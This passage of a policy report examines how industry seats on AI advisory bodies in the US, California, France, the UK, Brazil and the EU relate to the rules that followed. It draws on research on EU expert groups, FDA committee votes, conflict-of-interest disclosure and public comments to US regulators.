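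In its final report of March 2021, the commission asked Congress to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and to subsidise chip factories. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, as the American government already did, whereas the HLEG had backed a binding position on them. Congress passed large chip subsidies in 2022, though many lawmakers already supported them because of a chip shortage and rivalry with China. No general AI law followed, but Congress had asked the commission for advice on national security. Schmidt later became a major investor in Mistral, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes him as a long-standing opponent of EU regulation of AI.

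The homeland security department announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI had called for the board, under a provision that lets the department exempt its committees from the 1972 law. Thirteen of the 22 members, or 59 percent, ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Four led civil rights or other non-profit organisations. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for dividing responsibility for safety among cloud providers, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure.

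Biden's order made it binding on companies that trained the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Six months later, the same administration announced the members of the board, on which AI companies had a majority.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the homeland security department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology that month but named its first 13 members only in March 2026. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and nearly all the others also ran, founded or financed companies. Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, so the new members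 could not have advised him on that order as a council, though they may encourage him to go further.

### California: academics after a veto

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The same day, he announced that three experts would help California develop better rules. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

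Industry had no seats among the three leaders by the narrow count. But Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047. She had publicly criticised the bill in early August, nearly eight weeks before the veto. Newsom therefore knew Li's opinion of the bill when he vetoed it and chose her.

The group's June 2025 final report was stricter than that choice might suggest. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check their claims, that companies report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It took no position on any particular bill.

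Its effect on the text is unusually easy to follow. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto of SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers now risk fines of up to $1 million per violation.

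Companies still benefited when the legislature removed the independent audits that Wiener's July version of the bill would eventually have required, even though the report had favoured outside checks. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Compared with SB 1047, the law focuses much more on disclosure than on prevention, and it has no shutdown requirement.

### Whether industry seats go with lighter rules

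In these cases, more industry seats mostly coincide with lighter rules. The Brazilian jurists wrote the strictest text, and Trump's council serves a government that is trying to remove rules. But the order of events suggests that the governments' aims came first. Pacheco appointed lawyers because he wanted a law. Barrot attacked the model rules before Borne appointed her committee, and Trump revoked Biden's order more than a year before he named his council.

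The change of president in Washington is the clearest example. The reporting duty ended before Trump appointed any new members, so their views as a group cannot have caused this. Trump's aims can explain both the new policy and his choice of executives to advise on it.

Biden's board is an exception to the pattern, since company heads held a majority of its seats, yet Biden also imposed a binding duty to report. The government's aims explain this case too, because he wanted both safety rules and the companies' cooperation. But an explanation that fits every case so easily deserves some suspicion, because a government's aims are hard to measure separately from the rules it later makes, and anyone who looks hard enough will find an earlier speech that fits.

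California is the best evidence here that expert advice can have an independent effect. Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another a year later, and the main additions to the second bill followed the experts' report. When he vetoed the first, he said he still wanted rules, so the report may have done less to persuade him than to help him and Wiener agree on a text. Even so, it gave the legislature specific duties to copy into the bill, written by academics with few publicly known ties to industry.

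The table counts company employees, founders and investors as industry. It leaves out Clifford, who advised alone.

| Group | Appointed by | Industry seats | Government's earlier position | Advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, generative AI committee, 2023 | Prime minister | 7 of 15 (47%) | Against Parliament's model rules | Public investment, easier access to data, more competition | Binding EU rules for models, despite French resistance |
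| UK, AI Council, 2019 | Government | Mixed with academics | In favour of growth through AI | National strategy, research and skills | Strategy in 2021, no general AI law by the end of 2025 |
| Brazil, commission of jurists, 2022 | President of the Senate | None | Senate leadership wanted a fuller law | Bans, high-risk duties and strict liability | Weaker bill passed the Senate in 2024, no vote in the Chamber by the end of 2025 |
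| US, security commission, 2018 | Congress and two departments | 6 of 15 (40%) | Against a ban on autonomous weapons | Research money, chip subsidies, no weapons ban | Chip subsidies in 2022 |
| US, homeland security board, 2024 | Homeland security department | 13 of 22 (59%) | Binding duty to report safety tests | Voluntary framework | Trump revoked the reporting duty in 2025 |
| US, president's council, members named in 2026 | President | Nearly all | Against state AI laws | Too recent to compare | Order against state laws came before the members |
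| California, expert group, 2024 | Governor | 1 of 3 leaders | Vetoed a strict bill but wanted rules | Disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | SB 53, without mandatory audits |

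## Statistical studies of advisory committees

The dozen or so AI groups described so far are too few to separate the effect of a group's members from the aims of the officials who chose them. Researchers who study advisory committees in general have data on hundreds of groups and thousands of votes.

### Who gets into the Commission's expert groups

*Societal Inclusion in Expert Venues* (Gornitzka and Sverdrup, 2015) examined which kinds of organisation sat in each of the 1,236 expert groups in the European Commission's register in January 2007. Sixty percent of the groups had no members from outside interests of any kind, including business. An earlier paper on nearly the same data, *Who are the experts?* (Gornitzka and Sverdrup, 2008), concluded that officials from national administrations were by far the Commission's main source of information.

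The HLEG belonged to the other 40 percent, so the last column of the table is the better comparison for it.

| Type of organisation | Groups with at least one | Share of all 1,236 groups | Share of the 498 groups with outside interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 352 | 29% | 71% |
| NGOs | 207 | 17% | 42% |
| Professional associations | 156 | 13% | 31% |
| Trade unions and employers' organisations | 146 | 12% | 29% |
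| Consumer organisations | 96 | 8% | 19% |

These figures show only whether a group had any members of a given type, so a group with twenty companies and one NGO counts once in the row for companies and once in the row for NGOs. They also don't show whether anyone listened to the members.

Officials who invited companies to join a group were more likely to invite the companies' usual opponents too, as they did with the HLEG. Having a business member correlated moderately with having a consumer organisation (0.40) and with having an NGO (0.39).

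Gornitzka and Sverdrup also tested what made officials include outside interests. The best predictor was the number of interest groups active in a department's field. Departments that mainly spend EU money were about 12 percentage points more likely to include outside interests, and groups that helped prepare policy were about 8 points more likely. But all the factors together explained only a tenth of the variation, so a group's make-up depended mostly on things the researchers had not measured.

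*Interest group access to Commission expert groups varies substantially across policy areas* (Vikberg, 2020) measured the shares of different interests, rather than their presence, in all 223 expert groups that had interest group members at the time. It divided the members into "specific" interests, which have a clear role in production, and "diffuse" ones, such as environmental and consumer organisations. Specific interests outnumbered diffuse ones in most groups, often by a wide margin. Trade unions count as specific, so the result is not purely about business.

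The HLEG looks ordinary by this measure. On its December 2018 member list, four of the 24 people who count under Vikberg's definition represented diffuse interests, or about 17 percent. That is near the low end of the scale, where most of Vikberg's groups also lie. The cause of the HLEG's lean towards industry was probably not specific to AI.

Vikberg's results fit a political explanation for such an imbalance better than the usual one, that companies have technical knowledge officials need. The share of diffuse interests was about 25 percentage points higher in groups on farm subsidies and regional funds, where the public can easily see who gains, than in groups on regulation. It was also higher in newer departments, perhaps because older ones had formed their habits when the Commission was less open to campaigners. Groups on technically complex subjects did not have a lower share. This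 weakens the Commission's defence that the HLEG's task required so many companies, although Vikberg measured complexity only roughly, by whether a group included independent experts.

### Money, Brussels and the pool of candidates

Businesses may hold a high share of seats because most of the organisations that want one are businesses, rather than because officials prefer them. To check this, Rasmussen and Gross (2014), in *Biased access?*, compared the members of the Commission's advisory committees with the interest groups in the EU's register of lobbyists. Business dominated the committees, but registered business groups were not generally more likely to be selected than other registered groups.

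Suppose the register lists 700 business groups and 300 campaign groups, and officials give seats to 7 percent of each. Business gets 49 seats and campaigners get 21, even though officials treated both alike. Critics could still object that the register, like a list of applicants, favours organisations with money. The study makes it more plausible that industry's 46 percent share of the HLEG reflected who applied, but does not prove it.

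Organisations that work at the European level had an advantage over national ones, especially on permanent committees. This was no guarantee, as the European trade union confederation ETUC found with the HLEG. Larger lobbying budgets also helped, though Rasmussen and Gross found that how much they helped varied by type of group.

Chalmers (2013), in *A Politics of Expertise?*, used data on more than 800 expert groups and nearly 3,000 interest groups to test factors including money, staff, country of origin and lobbying aims. Resources, a European focus and existing ties to officials mattered most. Chalmers called this a story of "capital and capture". The result is compatible with Rasmussen and Gross's conclusion, although it sounds like the opposite. A rich campaign group may have a better chance of a seat than a poor trade association, and officials may still hear mostly from companies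 because more companies are rich.

This suggests that a fairer call for applications to AI advisory groups would change little unless someone also paid for poorer organisations to take part. The results apply less to the Advisory Forum, because the AI Act sets a balance requirement for its membership that the groups in these studies did not have to meet.

### Advisers who share the government's views

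American law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced," so the United States is a good place to check whether such a requirement works. It has more than 1,000 federal advisory committees with over 75,000 members. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) uses the campaign donations of more than 1,000 randomly chosen members, over 21 years and four administrations, to examine whether members share the politics of the president whose officials appoint them. The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones.

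Donations are an imperfect measure, since a chemist who donates to a Democrat may judge a pesticide the same way a Republican colleague would. But the pattern is consistent with officials choosing like-minded advisers, and it appeared even though the law requires committees to be balanced.

In *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (2001), Steven Balla and John Wright used the council that advises the environment agency on drinking water to argue that Congress can keep some control over an agency by creating a committee that reflects the interests active when it passed the law. The donation data count against this as a general rule, because members' politics followed those of the White House rather than those of the Congress that had created the committee. Feinstein and Hemel suggest that more specific membership rules, such as a required partisan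 balance, might give Congress more control. The same reasoning applies to the AI Act, which requires balance in the Advisory Forum without defining it.

Advisory committees can give political appointees the analysis they want when they cannot get it from their own staff. In data on 16 departments over two decades, appointees relied on committees more when their civil servants disagreed with the president. Republican administrations used them more at agencies with liberal staff, and Democratic administrations used them more at agencies with conservative staff.

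Feinstein and Hemel followed four advisory committees. In two cases, the appointees prevailed despite staff opposition. One was the committee on childhood lead poisoning under George W. Bush, where the health department had rejected candidates the staff favoured and appointed others, some with ties to the lead industry. In a third case, on family immigration detention under Barack Obama, agency officials blocked the committee's reforms. The fourth, on air pollution under Donald Trump, was still undecided when they wrote.

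These cases suggest a middle position between the critics and the Commission. The members did not change the leaders' minds, but they helped the leaders overcome resistance, so the outcome might have been different without them. The HLEG could have had a similar effect if officials who wanted binding rules used its recommendations to persuade colleagues who did not. The comparison with Brussels is loose, though, because a new president replaces thousands of officials and the Commission has no equivalent change of party.

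### Drug committees and their votes

The HLEG adopted its guidelines as one text for all 52 members, so researchers cannot tell from it what a Google employee would have written alone, or what the group would have written without that employee. Committees that vote leave a record for each member. If two doctors vote differently on the same drug after seeing the same data, and only one has ties to the manufacturer, the drug's quality cannot explain the difference.

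The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has many advisory committees, which advise it on whether drugs are safe and effective enough to sell. Members vote in public, and for years the agency read out their financial ties at the start of meetings. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), by Peter Lurie and colleagues at the campaign group Public Citizen, uses these records to study 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Overall, 28 percent of voting attendees disclosed a conflict, but the agency excluded only about 1 percent of members because of one.

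Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes without the conflicted members. In most of the meetings they could test, the vote would have been slightly less favorable to the drug, but the majority would not have changed at any meeting. Public Citizen wanted stricter rules on conflicts, so it had no reason to play down the effect of conflicts.

The recount could understate the true effect. It removes a person's vote but not what that person said in the discussion, and in those years members usually voted one after another, so an early vote could influence later ones.

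Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed far more data in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from those who also had ties to its competitors. The table gives her odds ratios, which compare each group with members who had no ties. The last column converts each ratio into the chance of a favourable vote when a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting favourably.

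| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Raising one member's chance of voting for the sponsor from 50 to 60 percent rarely changes the committee's decision. In a committee of 11 whose members vote independently, the sponsor wins a majority half the time if no member has ties to it, and about 52 percent of the time if one member is tied only to the sponsor. With five such members, who make up 45 percent of the committee, close to industry's share of the HLEG, the sponsor wins 62 percent of the time. If all five sit on the sponsor's advisory board, it wins 87 percent of the time. Real committee members look at the same evidence and often agree by a wide margin, so in practice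 these ties would change the outcome of fewer votes.

A favourable vote from an FDA advisory committee does not guarantee approval. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the committees' advice with the FDA's decisions between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency went against the advice in roughly a fifth of cases, usually by being stricter.

The drug studies do not prove that money changes votes, because companies may recruit doctors who already favor their products. Mohamed Abdalla suspects a similar self-selection among AI academics. An official choosing members has little need to know which explanation is right, since the committee favors the companies either way, but the answer matters for judging the doctors fairly.

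The studies apply best to HLEG academics with company funding, such as Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, and less well to people who held industry seats. The industry representative on an FDA drug committee has no vote, so the studies include no one in the position of a Google employee on the HLEG. Such a person presumably leans further towards the company than a professor with a grant does.

The reassuring result about members with ties to several companies may not apply to AI. When the FDA reviews a drug, the sponsor's competitors often want it to fail, so a doctor paid by both the sponsor and a competitor has reasons to support approval and reasons to oppose it. Google and Microsoft compete for customers, but both opposed a duty to publish information about copyrighted training material, so taking money from both does not make a laboratory more independent on that issue.

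### Whether declaring an interest helps

The Commission's rules, the AI Act and the FDA all rely on members declaring their interests. In the Crawford and Sobel model, disclosure works because an official who knows the adviser's bias can allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how well people do that.

Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another student who could study the jar up close. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the guess was high suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when the guesser knew.

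The guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough. Their guesses were still more than a dollar higher than without disclosure, and they earned less while their advisers earned more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and some may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

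Officials have advantages that the students lacked. They deal with the same companies for years, can ask a second adviser and can look up some claims. Disclosing an interest can also embarrass an adviser publicly, a risk the anonymous students did not face. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it.

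That last effect works only if people outside the appointing body can read the declarations. The Scientific Panel's declarations are public, so a professor who hopes to join may hesitate to take money from an AI company. The Commission kept the HLEG's forms secret, so the forms could not publicly embarrass members or deter them from taking such money. If the coin experiment is any guide, officials who read the forms privately may not have corrected enough for the declared interests.

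### What companies tell American AI regulators

Research on AI policy itself has fewer recorded decisions to work with. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, which looks at regulatory capture in the United States, meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. Asked how companies exert influence, they most often described:

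- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- academic capture, for example through research funding (10)
- information management, or controlling what officials learn (9)
- the status that companies enjoy among officials (7)
- influence over the media (7)

A seat on an expert group could serve several of these purposes, especially the first and the fourth. The study counts how many people mentioned each channel but doesn't measure how well the channel works. It is most useful as a list of what to look for, and it suggests that researchers who count only seats will miss most of the ways companies might exert influence.

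The fourth item, information, is the easiest to check because American agencies usually publish the comments they receive on possible rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against comments marked up by hand.

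At equal length, comments from universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. One would expect the opposite if companies dominated regulators through superior information.

Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues see a possible division of labour, in which companies make informal arguments and their associations make the legal ones. The HLEG included both, so a count that leaves out associations may omit the better-prepared part of industry.

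About half of business comments cited the company's own work, which was not reliably different from the rate for other groups. Of the 779 organisations and people in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. When companies cited their own research, 64 percent of it was preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 percent for universities. Regulators who rely on a company's account of its own models are therefore often reading work that has not passed peer review.

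A citation count is a crude measure of information. A company that knows how often its model gives dangerous answers can tell a regulator something new in one sentence without citing anything, and may prefer to do so in a private meeting. The study also covers only the United States and only written comments, which anyone may submit. Still, it weakens the argument that officials must give companies many seats because other people know too little. Universities and campaign groups evidently have plenty of relevant research, even if they lack the companies' inside knowledge of the products.

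Tran and colleagues did not test whether supplying evidence changes rules, and the earlier research they review is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Other researchers who compared large numbers of comments with final rules found weak links at best. In an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies had left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

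The same caution applies to the mentions of the HLEG's guidelines in the white paper and the AI Act. A stronger test of how much the group mattered to companies would compare companies with a seat on the HLEG to similar companies without one, using what each asked for in the public consultation on the white paper. If the members got no more of what they asked for than the others, their seats probably added little to their other lobbying.
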